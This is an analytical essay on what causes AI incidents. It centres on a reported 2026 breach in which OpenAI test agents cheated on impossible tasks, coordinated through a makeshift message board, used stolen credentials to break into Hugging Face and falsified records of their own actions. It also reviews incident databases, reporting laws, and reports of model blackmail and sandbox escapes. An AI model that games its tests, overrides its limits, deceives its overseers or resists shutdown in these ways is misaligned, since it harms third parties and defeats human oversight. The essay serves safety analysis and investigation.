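Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away most agents' reason to cheat in July, but the habit of cheating was older than this test. The note of 12 May came from an agent whose training task depended on a file it could not get. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks in training either, and says it is hard to make sure every task is solvable when there are so many.

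METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a long time. One agent asked for Hugging Face credentials, another found and used them, and others built on what that second agent did. A lone agent might still have managed a small intrusion. On 13 May, an agent in training that did have permission to use the internet had already tried someone's exposed Hugging Face login while searching for the missing file.

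The agents sometimes influenced one another strongly. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But in METR's sample, only 25 of the 100 recruits were responding to an assignment from another agent, and 21 gave helping other agents as a reason. Most had a reason of their own, so an attack would probably have gone ahead without this influence.

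#### The safeguards OpenAI left out

OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure what its models could do. After the breach, it ran ExploitGym again with the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold. This is an ablation like the ones xAI ran on Grok's instructions, except that OpenAI published a figure. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

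A 100-fold reduction is very large for one agent but less reassuring for a test with tens of thousands. It would have left seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would probably have achieved far less than 700 did, but a single agent found the credentials that started the attack. If one agent in a thousand were inclined to start a message board, a test with 20,000 agents would include about 20 of them.

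OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, on-call staff worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but let the test continue.

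#### Flaws and warnings

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI unintentionally tested what happens when one software flaw is fixed. It blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator control and restricted what they could ask the shared service to do. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet through another flaw, as Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict.

Removing the shared service, as OpenAI did after the breach, would have been much more effective. The service was a common cause of two failures, since the agents used it both to contact one another and to reach the internet. The separation between agents and their separation from the internet were therefore not independent layers of defence.

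OpenAI missed at least three chances to act on what its staff knew: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The warning memo at Babcock & Wilcox had stalled in much the same way. The shorter of OpenAI's two accounts concedes that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have". Stopping the tests for good on any of those dates would have prevented the July breach, but pausing them and then running the same model in the same environment would probably only have delayed it.

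### Seven factors with fewer origins

Removing almost any of the seven factors would probably have prevented the breach or made it much smaller, so asking what would have happened without each one does little to rank them. The same was true of the Uber crash. Asking how the factors arose is more useful.

OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The company believes that unauthorised communication arose from training with an official tool for collaboration. It also accidentally rewarded cheating whenever an agent cheated successfully in training. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration might also explain why agents obeyed one another, though METR did not investigate this. If these explanations are right, all four patterns of misalignment have a common cause in how OpenAI trained the model. Willison (2026) had suspected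 this from an earlier OpenAI presentation, and wrote that the behaviour's appearance during training might be the key to what went wrong.

The missing safeguards and the neglected warnings also look related. OpenAI protected customers from its models more carefully than it protected itself and third parties during internal tests, and its staff treated strange behaviour in a test as tolerable. The software flaws had a separate origin, because another company, JFrog, develops the software, but OpenAI gave thousands of agents access to a single copy of it.

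Training passes much of the dominance test. The agents went out of bounds on ordinary training tasks and on ExploitGym, both before and after the July repairs. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. Some sort of break-out therefore stayed likely under weak safeguards even when the tasks, the flaws and the model varied, but not under the production setup. This means training was the dominant cause only while safeguards were weak, and Cotra's threat model counts as a single chain only under the same condition.

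Weak safeguards do not explain the breach on their own either, because a model that gave up on impossible tasks would have done little harm in the same environment. The breach required both weak safeguards and a model that kept trying. A many-cause explanation fits best, but with two main causes, OpenAI's training and its handling of internal tests, rather than seven.

### Four readings of the breach

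OpenAI blames failures of both alignment and security, and the evidence supports this. Its technical report is less convincing when it attributes the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. By OpenAI's own account these were connected, whereas "confluence" suggests a coincidence. Impossible tasks led persistent agents to look for help, and so to find one another. These events were also not very rare, because agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have set up similar message boards.

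#### A model that wanted to pass an exam

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, gave a single-chain explanation on X soon after OpenAI's announcement. Common Dreams quotes his view that the model "wanted to do well on an exam" and saw hacking Hugging Face as the easiest way to get a good result.

METR's evidence supports the first claim well. The agents reasoned constantly about how to pass, and METR found no sign that they meant to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. The second claim is misleading, because the easiest way to pass was to hand in the flags. Some agents also did things that wanting a good mark does not explain. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that other agents could learn from the result. One agent described itself as altruistic while considering this. The exam explains why the agents began to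 cheat, but by 11 July many of them were working for the group.

Critics disagreed about whether to call this "rogue" behaviour. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people who use the word confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but argues that it was still a misaligned AI going rogue. They disagree mostly about the label, since both trace the harm to a system that pursued its score in a way its developers did not intend. Khlaaf's point about faulty rewards applies better to training, which had rewarded cheating, than to the test, whose scoring had a fault that the agents never exploited.

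#### A deeper problem than OpenAI admits

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI sees the problem as mostly "prosaic", a matter of broken tasks, unpatched software and missing monitors. He argues that developers will always set some impossible tasks by mistake, want persistent models and make some security errors, so a plan for alignment has to work despite these. In his view, the root problem is that training produced models that tried to cheat at all. He thinks that blocking each method of cheating leaves that tendency in place and might even teach models to cheat only when nobody will catch them.

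The agents' reasoning is good evidence for this. They often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, and then did it anyway. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. A model that had simply misunderstood its instructions would not behave like this, and clearer instructions about scope might not have helped much.

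The 100-fold reduction counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's view, because it suggests that the same kind of model behaves much better in a different setting. He would answer that a better prompt suppresses the symptoms. If he is right, models that OpenAI has trained not to repeat this incident will still cheat in ways the training did not cover, whereas if the trouble is prosaic, as OpenAI thinks, they should mostly stop. Some evidence also suggests that the agents had real but weak scruples. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretences, or at least from a hacked system, because it regarded this as social engineering.

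Mowshowitz does not blame training alone. He thinks the most alarming failure was that staff saw agents exchanging messages and did not tell the people in charge.

#### Ordinary negligence

Klonick (2026), in the Lawfare article *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI cut corners and that talk of powerful AI distracted people from this. She writes that OpenAI's first announcement described models so capable that they fought their way out, which made the apology an advertisement as well. In her view, the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, said that OpenAI should probably have isolated the test environment from the rest of the world, though he said he did not know the details of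 its setup.

Klonick wrote on 29 July, four weeks before the detailed reports came out, and those reports weaken one part of her case. The agents used several previously unknown flaws and returned after OpenAI had closed one route, which is not much like walking through an open door. The models' ability contributed to the breach, since the environment would have contained a weaker model.

The rest of Klonick's case is stronger than she could have known. OpenAI ran the agents that hacked most persistently without the monitors it used elsewhere. Its staff knew by late May that agents were sending messages and reaching the internet without permission, and they resumed testing on 7 July without understanding what those messages meant. This is better evidence of negligence than the escape itself, because the danger was foreseeable by July. Klonick also didn't need to treat capability and negligence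 as competing explanations, since a company should take more care with a more capable model. OpenAI's defence that its models were surprisingly good at hacking is weak because the test was meant to find out how good they were.

### What the outside investigators could conclude

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the beginning of the agents' messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

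The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed. METR answered that it had, because of the impossible tasks. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how well OpenAI responded and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

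These terms limited which explanations the investigation could support. METR's findings are very informative about motives, and so about Wildeford's reading. But METR could not have confirmed Mowshowitz's claim about training or Klonick's about negligence, even if they were true, because the test was the only cause outside the agents that it had permission to examine. This is another example of the "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" principle, although METR stated the limits openly. Someone who read only its report might conclude that the impossible tasks mattered more than OpenAI's decision to keep testing.

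METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication. The counts of unsolved tasks, the 100-fold reduction and the extra day's warning are therefore OpenAI's own figures.

METR's findings changed as its access to data improved. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR suspected that much was missing, and OpenAI then calculated that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set for the third visit, and METR discovered only then that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. They did so in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small tests. METR would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned.

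The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments, too many for people to read even in six days. METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule out that it had.

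OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that none of the removed information was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

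The investigators had no access to the main research model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it limited METR to studying what the agents had already done. METR could not rerun them with the message board removed, or tell them that nobody would check how they found the flag. OpenAI kept the encrypted copies, so someone could still run those tests in a better-isolated environment.

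## How incident databases and reporting rules record causes

Most AI incidents get a few news articles and no investigation like METR's at OpenAI. Researchers have collected those articles and labelled more than a thousand incidents by harm, technology and cause. So far, counts of how many incidents had one cause and how many had several depend more on the labelling schemes than on the incidents.

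### One arrest under three schemes

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, with about four reports each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Nearly every entry has basic facts such as the date and the organisation that deployed the system. Labels for causes and harms come from separate, optional schemes, and most entries lack them.

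Incident 72 shows how the schemes differ. In 2017 a Palestinian man working on a building site in a West Bank settlement posted a photo on Facebook with the words "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated them into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and released him a few hours later. According to the AI Incident Database's *Report 1301*, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

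The first row below gives the codes Pittaras and McGregor chose for this incident in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The other two rows are based on a reading of the schemes' published definitions.

| Scheme | Codes for the arrest | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | Goal: translation. Methods: neural network, distributional learning. Failures: distributional bias, limited training data | Several in each field |
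| CSET harm scheme | Harmed: the arrested man. Event: the arrest. System: Facebook's translator. Link: police acted on the translation | Several in some fields |
| MIT causal scheme | Entity: AI, or perhaps human. Intent: unintentional. Timing: after deployment | One in each field |

GMF allows the most causes. News articles seldom explain how a system worked, so coders also consult similar incidents and their own technical knowledge, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". The two failures listed for the arrest may be a single fault, because if Facebook had too little text in some Arabic dialects, that could have skewed what the software learned. GMF covers only technical causes, so it has no label for the officers' failure to ask someone who could read Arabic.

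The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed its scheme to classify harm rather than explain it. A coder must identify who was harmed, the harmful event, the AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, coders can give several answers to some questions, such as the basis on which people were harmed unequally. But once a coder has found the link to the AI, other contributing factors matter much less to the classification.

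The MIT scheme records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" option. For the arrest, a coder has to choose between the software that made the mistake and the police who relied on it. Timing is also hard to code, because the harm came after deployment but any shortage of training data came before. MIT classifies only 2% of incidents in the database as pre-deployment, but that figure is a poor guide to when the causes arose.

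### Studies that record several factors

Pittaras and McGregor tried GMF on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. They describe some failures as "multicausal", such as a biased system whose developers cannot diagnose the bias because the model is not transparent. About half of all their labels were only "potential", meaning educated guesses. They say a system's goal is nearly always known. If it was known in all 41 incidents, about 60% of the labels for methods and causes were guesses.

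*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for analyzing incidents that includes more than technical faults. System factors come from an agent's training, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors come from its task, its tools and the information it encounters. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

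EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak and find a factor of each type: Copilot's software did not filter the email or block the disclosure, the inbox contained malicious text, and the model either mistook the instructions for the user's or followed them despite recognising the difference.

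Factors of all three types can belong to a single chain, because in this framework system and contextual factors produce the cognitive errors. The weak defences may even pass the dominance test in this case, since an attacker whose first email fails can write another.

A fault tree is better suited to the question, because it records how factors combine. An analyst starts with the harm and works backwards, writing "and" where several causes were necessary and "or" where any one would have been enough. For the Facebook arrest, an "and" just below the harm would join a wrong translation and a decision to act on it unchecked. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) used language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes this as fault-tree analysis. Mylius's method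 could cover a whole database cheaply, but a model working only from news articles can produce a plausible tree without evidence that the causes combined that way.

#### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers gave each incident one "primary" code, for the failure closest to the harm. They mention contributing failures in their worked examples but did not count them.

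| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or another technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that model defects are not the main problem, and that severe harms to children usually involve several factors. Their counts give some support to the first conclusion but cannot support the second, because each incident is coded for only one primary failure. Even if primary failures differ between incidents, that does not show that any one incident had several causes.

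Each of the three worked examples includes more than one failure. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the detector's unreliability as primary and the lack of a human check as contributing. By their own rule, they arguably should have reversed the two, because the check would have come after the detector's mistake and closer to the harm. They also write that the model's error was ordinary and that the response procedure made it severe. Another coder could reasonably have put this incident in the first row of the table instead of the third.

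The researchers measured how often coders agreed on 150 incidents. The score for failure codes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. Coders had the most trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. The two codes in each pair share a row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the counts for individual codes.

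### What the databases leave out

Ezell and colleagues note that databases built from news articles lack the evidence an investigator would need most, such as records of what an agent read, reasoned and did. For most incidents, the search for causes therefore ends where the journalists' reporting ended. For example, the AI Incident Database attributes offensive remarks by Luda, a Korean chatbot, to "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might trace remarks like these to the instructions a company gave its human raters.

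Coverage is also patchy. CSET's scheme covered 214 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and Sidhu and colleagues say nobody has applied any of the schemes to the full database. A partial exception is *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which used a language model to classify every incident under the MIT schemes and rate the severity of harm. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

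Human coders disagree too. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Classifications of intent also vary widely between schemes. An earlier CSET scheme, whose counts appear in the AI Incident Database, classified 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. The MIT tracker now classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. Deliberate misuse may have become more common, but the two schemes also cover different incidents and use different definitions.

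The most serious gap for the dominance test is the shortage of recorded near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used system for recording AI near misses, although other high-risk industries have such systems. To find out whether a cause usually leads to harm, researchers need cases in which the cause was present and no harm followed. Davis-Besse was such a case for Three Mile Island. Facebook was translating about two billion pieces of text a day around the time of the arrest. It must have made many mistakes that led to no arrest, which suggests that the wrong translation was not enough by itself. But the database does not record how often somebody noticed a dangerous mistranslation in time.

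Even companies that monitor their own systems miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This figure covers only how incidents were detected, not their causes.

### What developers must report

The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, the deadline is between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and companies give definitive root causes in a final report. Because the second question uses the singular "cause", it encourages companies to give a single-chain explanation.

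The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI required companies to report the "chain of events" that led to an incident and a "root cause analysis", including the factors behind the system's harmful outputs (quoted in Ezell and colleagues). A company could satisfy this with either a single-chain or a many-cause explanation. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to conduct the analysis or what evidence to use.

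California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control that causes death or injury.
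- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. These categories describe an outcome or what a model did, so a developer can tell that an incident qualifies without knowing why it happened. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, but not a causal analysis. The fourth category is useful because it can cover a dangerous event before anyone is hurt, whereas the EU's definition mainly covers harm that has already occurred.

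The OECD's proposed reporting framework, which is not a law, covers causes more directly. It separates direct causes from contributing factors, offers categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error, and lets the reporter describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system. Reports in this form would at least record several factors if the company knew of them.

### Why no trustworthy share exists

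Nobody can yet say what share of AI incidents had many causes. The share would be zero if counted from Jiao and colleagues' primary codes, because each incident has only one such code, and high if counted from GMF, because its coders usually list several technical causes.

Complete and accurate lists of factors would not show whether one factor dominates either. In the earlier example with three factors, suppose coders recorded every factor present whenever the outcome occurred. If all three factors are necessary, the coders find three every time. If A dominates but also needs B or C, they find an average of 2.8, because B and C are common. If any one factor is enough, they find an average of only 1.1, although no factor dominates. A database could therefore show nearly three factors per incident with or without a dominant one.

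A useful estimate of the share of AI incidents with several separate causes would need a random sample of incidents, the developers' own logs, and near misses from the same systems. If the coding were reliable, a sample of 100 incidents would give the share to within about ten percentage points. Coders would first have to decide which factors arose separately and whether one dominated, but none of the GMF, CSET and MIT schemes has a field for either judgment.

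## Which kind of explanation predicts incidents better

Databases have not shown which kind of explanation fits AI incidents better, but old forecasts might. Some people expected a single chain, and others expected several causes to combine. If one group foresaw more of what went wrong, that would be a reason to trust its predictions about future accidents.

### Four things to get right

A forecaster can be right or wrong about four separate things:

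- What kind of behaviour the system will show.
- Under what conditions that behaviour will do harm.
- How often harm will occur, and how bad it will be.
- Which change would prevent it.

In the invented database case, someone who knew how the developers scored the agent could have predicted that it would delete files people needed. But they would also have had to know about the backup to predict whether the company would lose an hour's work or a year's orders.

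Only statements made before an incident are useful here, because afterwards anyone can list several contributing factors or start a chain from one of them. People also tend to remember and repeat the early statements that came true, so the forecasts below probably look better than a random sample would.

### Forecasts from a single cause

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with very different goals would come to behave alike, because some things help with almost any goal. They would protect themselves, guard their goals against change, and show "drives toward the acquisition of resources". His example was a chess-playing robot, which cannot win while it is off and can calculate further with more computers. In a talk published by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), he warned that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful".

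Chess programs have turned out to be harmless. They could already beat the best human players when Omohundro spoke, and they have improved a great deal since, but none is known to have tried to take over other computers. He could reply that they only search board positions and that nothing in them represents an off switch.

Language models have come closer to what he described. According to The Jerusalem Post, in a 2025 test set in a simulated company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios when its continued operation seemed threatened. Other developers' models behaved similarly. To pass a test, agents in the Hugging Face breach collected credentials that nobody had given them.

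Omohundro's account does not fit the incidents perfectly. He expected nearly all systems to protect "their utility measurement systems from corruption", meaning that they would not want to fake their own success. The Hugging Face agents, however, spent days looking for ways to fool their scorer. This may not contradict him, since a system whose real goal is a high score has reason to fool the scorer, but a reader of his paper would not have expected it.

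The models may also protect themselves for a different reason. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic as tracing the blackmail to internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If so, the models were imitating stories rather than reasoning that a system achieves nothing once it is off. Better training text might remove an imitated habit, but a capable model could still reach Omohundro's conclusion by itself. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in its original blackmail tests. Omohundro allowed for such progress when he said people would have to design these systems very carefully.

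He predicted the kind of behaviour well but specified little else. His claim covered "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", but he gave no way to tell which systems were powerful enough, so a harmless system can't count as evidence against the claim.

Warnings about reward hacking were more specific. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed it as one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, described a 2018 program that was supposed to play a video game well but instead exploited a bug to raise its score. They added that agents could hack their rewards "by breaking out of their containers". In 2026 OpenAI's agents did break out of a test environment to look for a way to cheat.

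Williams and Yampolskiy also mentioned a remedy, a tripwire that shuts an AI down when its score is suspiciously high. The tripwire would probably have triggered too late at Hugging Face, because the agents attacked before handing in their answers. The early warnings correctly described the behaviour and even the route, but did not include an estimate of how often cheating would cause harm beyond a spoiled test result.

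### Forecasts from many causes

A few weeks before the Uber crash, Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*. He wrote that regulators must treat such accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability", and listed the conditions that make them likely. AI systems are opaque, so operators cannot easily see what is going wrong. The systems also act fast and connect to other systems, so errors spread before anyone can stop them. Operators trust automation too much, and their employers have aims besides safety. Like Perrow, he feared that safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity.

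Much of this was true of the Uber crash, from the inattentive operator to the emergency braking that Uber had switched off. Maas expected the worst accidents to happen quickly, with little notice. "We may not get many warning shots," he wrote. But developers have had a great many warning shots, and Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Maas also noted that people may not know what a near miss with AI looks like. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 and did not understand what it meant.

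He thought AI would be safer where people carry out its decisions slowly, because they would have time to notice errors. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, already under way when he wrote, is a counterexample, because officials had years to notice their errors and did not.

Williams and Yampolskiy also belong in this group, despite their warning about reward hacking. They proposed studying the properties of a whole system "instead of seeking a root cause". An analyst using their guide rates a system for Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, and combines the ratings to estimate the risk of an accident. The analyst estimates the likely damage from two more ratings, one for the energy in the system and one for how poorly people understand the technology. The analyst also records how quickly the AI's output takes effect and whether anyone is watching.

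One of the guide's worked examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted hate speech on Twitter in 2016. The guide gave Tay the highest of its four accident ratings but a low rating for damage, and recommended that a person check each post. Nine years later, Grok did much the same on that network, and xAI then said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. The guide's forecast appears to have been right in this case, but anyone who remembered Tay could have made it without the guide.

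They were worse at predicting severity. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most about $200 of damage, then added a footnote about one that got so tangled in a sleeping woman's hair that paramedics had to free her. They presented this as news but cited a 2015 article, so they had missed an accident that had already happened. They also wrote that current AI systems "either make no attempt to escape or lack the ability to break out". That was reasonable in 2021 and wrong by 2026, though they had warned that more dangerous systems might come sooner than people expected. They recommended air gapping those systems, which means keeping them off every outside network.

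Air gapping would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. However, nearly every team testing capable agents would get the same high ratings and long list of precautions from the guide. OpenAI could have learned from it to be careful, but not that this test was more dangerous than the company's others.

Some many-cause forecasts are still unresolved. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let AI agents repair faults in their online services. He predicts that the agents will eventually encounter a fault too complicated for them, make it worse by trying to fix it, and leave people to untangle both the fault and the attempted repairs. He describes the behaviour and the conditions in detail but gives no date, so the forecast can be confirmed but never refuted.

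### The strike on Minab

Maas expected the problem to be worst in military use, where speed is an advantage and information is unreliable. During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Palantir's AI system Maven, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

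Palantir denies that the evidence points to its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the officials are right, the strike had several causes and closely resembles what Maas described. But an out-of-date record of the building could have misled human planners too, however slowly they worked. In that case the record would be closer to a dominant cause, and AI would have contributed mainly by increasing the number of strikes. The strike cannot count as a success for either kind of forecast until someone publishes how the school came to be a target and whether the warnings reached the person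 who approved it.

### The same behaviour from four developers

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each reported that a model had entered a real organisation's systems while trying to complete a hacking exercise. If different models, trained separately, do the same thing in different surroundings, a shared tendency to pursue the task past its limits may be a dominant cause.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In the exercises, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Google's Gemini had instructions to attack a fictional company with the same name as a real one.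 It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found online in two others, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Meta said its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

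The incidents happened in less varied settings than the list of developers suggests. One contractor, Irregular, ran the tests at Google and Meta. It told Reuters that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, and told Sabin much the same about Google's. The error in Irregular's tests was therefore a common cause of all three companies' incidents. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence for a shared tendency, because OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet through an unknown flaw. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* also provides better evidence. It describes a British safety evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

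Sources also disagree about whether the Gemini and Claude incidents involved the same behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google called its case "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it realised that the companies were real. That explanation can be tested by correcting the mistake and seeing whether the model carries on. Anthropic did something close to this when it edited one transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that they were more likely to do real harm. A false belief therefore does not fully explain Claude's conduct, though it may explain Gemini's.

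This recurrence also raises doubts about one of Maas's remedies. He suggested that society would be safer with a variety of AI designs, so that a single fault could not make them all fail. Models from four developers varied little in this respect, perhaps because all four train similar kinds of model to finish difficult tasks.

### Where the same tendency did little harm

The best evidence against a dominant cause is that the tendency seldom led to a break-in. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or roughly one per 47,000 transcripts. The true rate was probably higher, because some of those tests had no internet access, one incident could involve several runs, and the search missed a batch containing the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

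The tendency can pass or fail the dominance test, depending on the period considered. In a single run, a break-in was very unlikely even when the model could reach the internet. At the same rate, a company that ran a million such tests would expect about twenty break-ins.

Safeguards made a large difference. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's models never broke out of its own isolation software to reach outside systems that were off limits. They exploited some errors in how staff had set up the software, but compromised nothing outside it. Mills reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to escape from such an environment at a rate of 1.5% in tests it could pass only by escaping. OpenAI's experiments after the breach, which used the safeguards from its public products, also suggest that safeguards make a difference.

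Anthropic also found milder misbehaviour outside the four cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data, sometimes on US government sites, with "minimal real-world impact". A forecaster who knew only that the models tended to misbehave would have expected all these episodes, but could not have predicted which would be serious.

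Someone who expects a single chain can still argue that safeguards hold only against models too weak to defeat them. The Hugging Face agents did defeat theirs, and a stronger model could make several safeguards fail together. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard that breach as a one-off and expect milder incidents now that controls are better. Other AI executives and researchers, Mills says, doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour. If serious break-ins become rarer over the next few years as companies improve their controls, even though models keep getting better at hacking, that will support the many-cause explanation.

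### Hedgehogs and foxes

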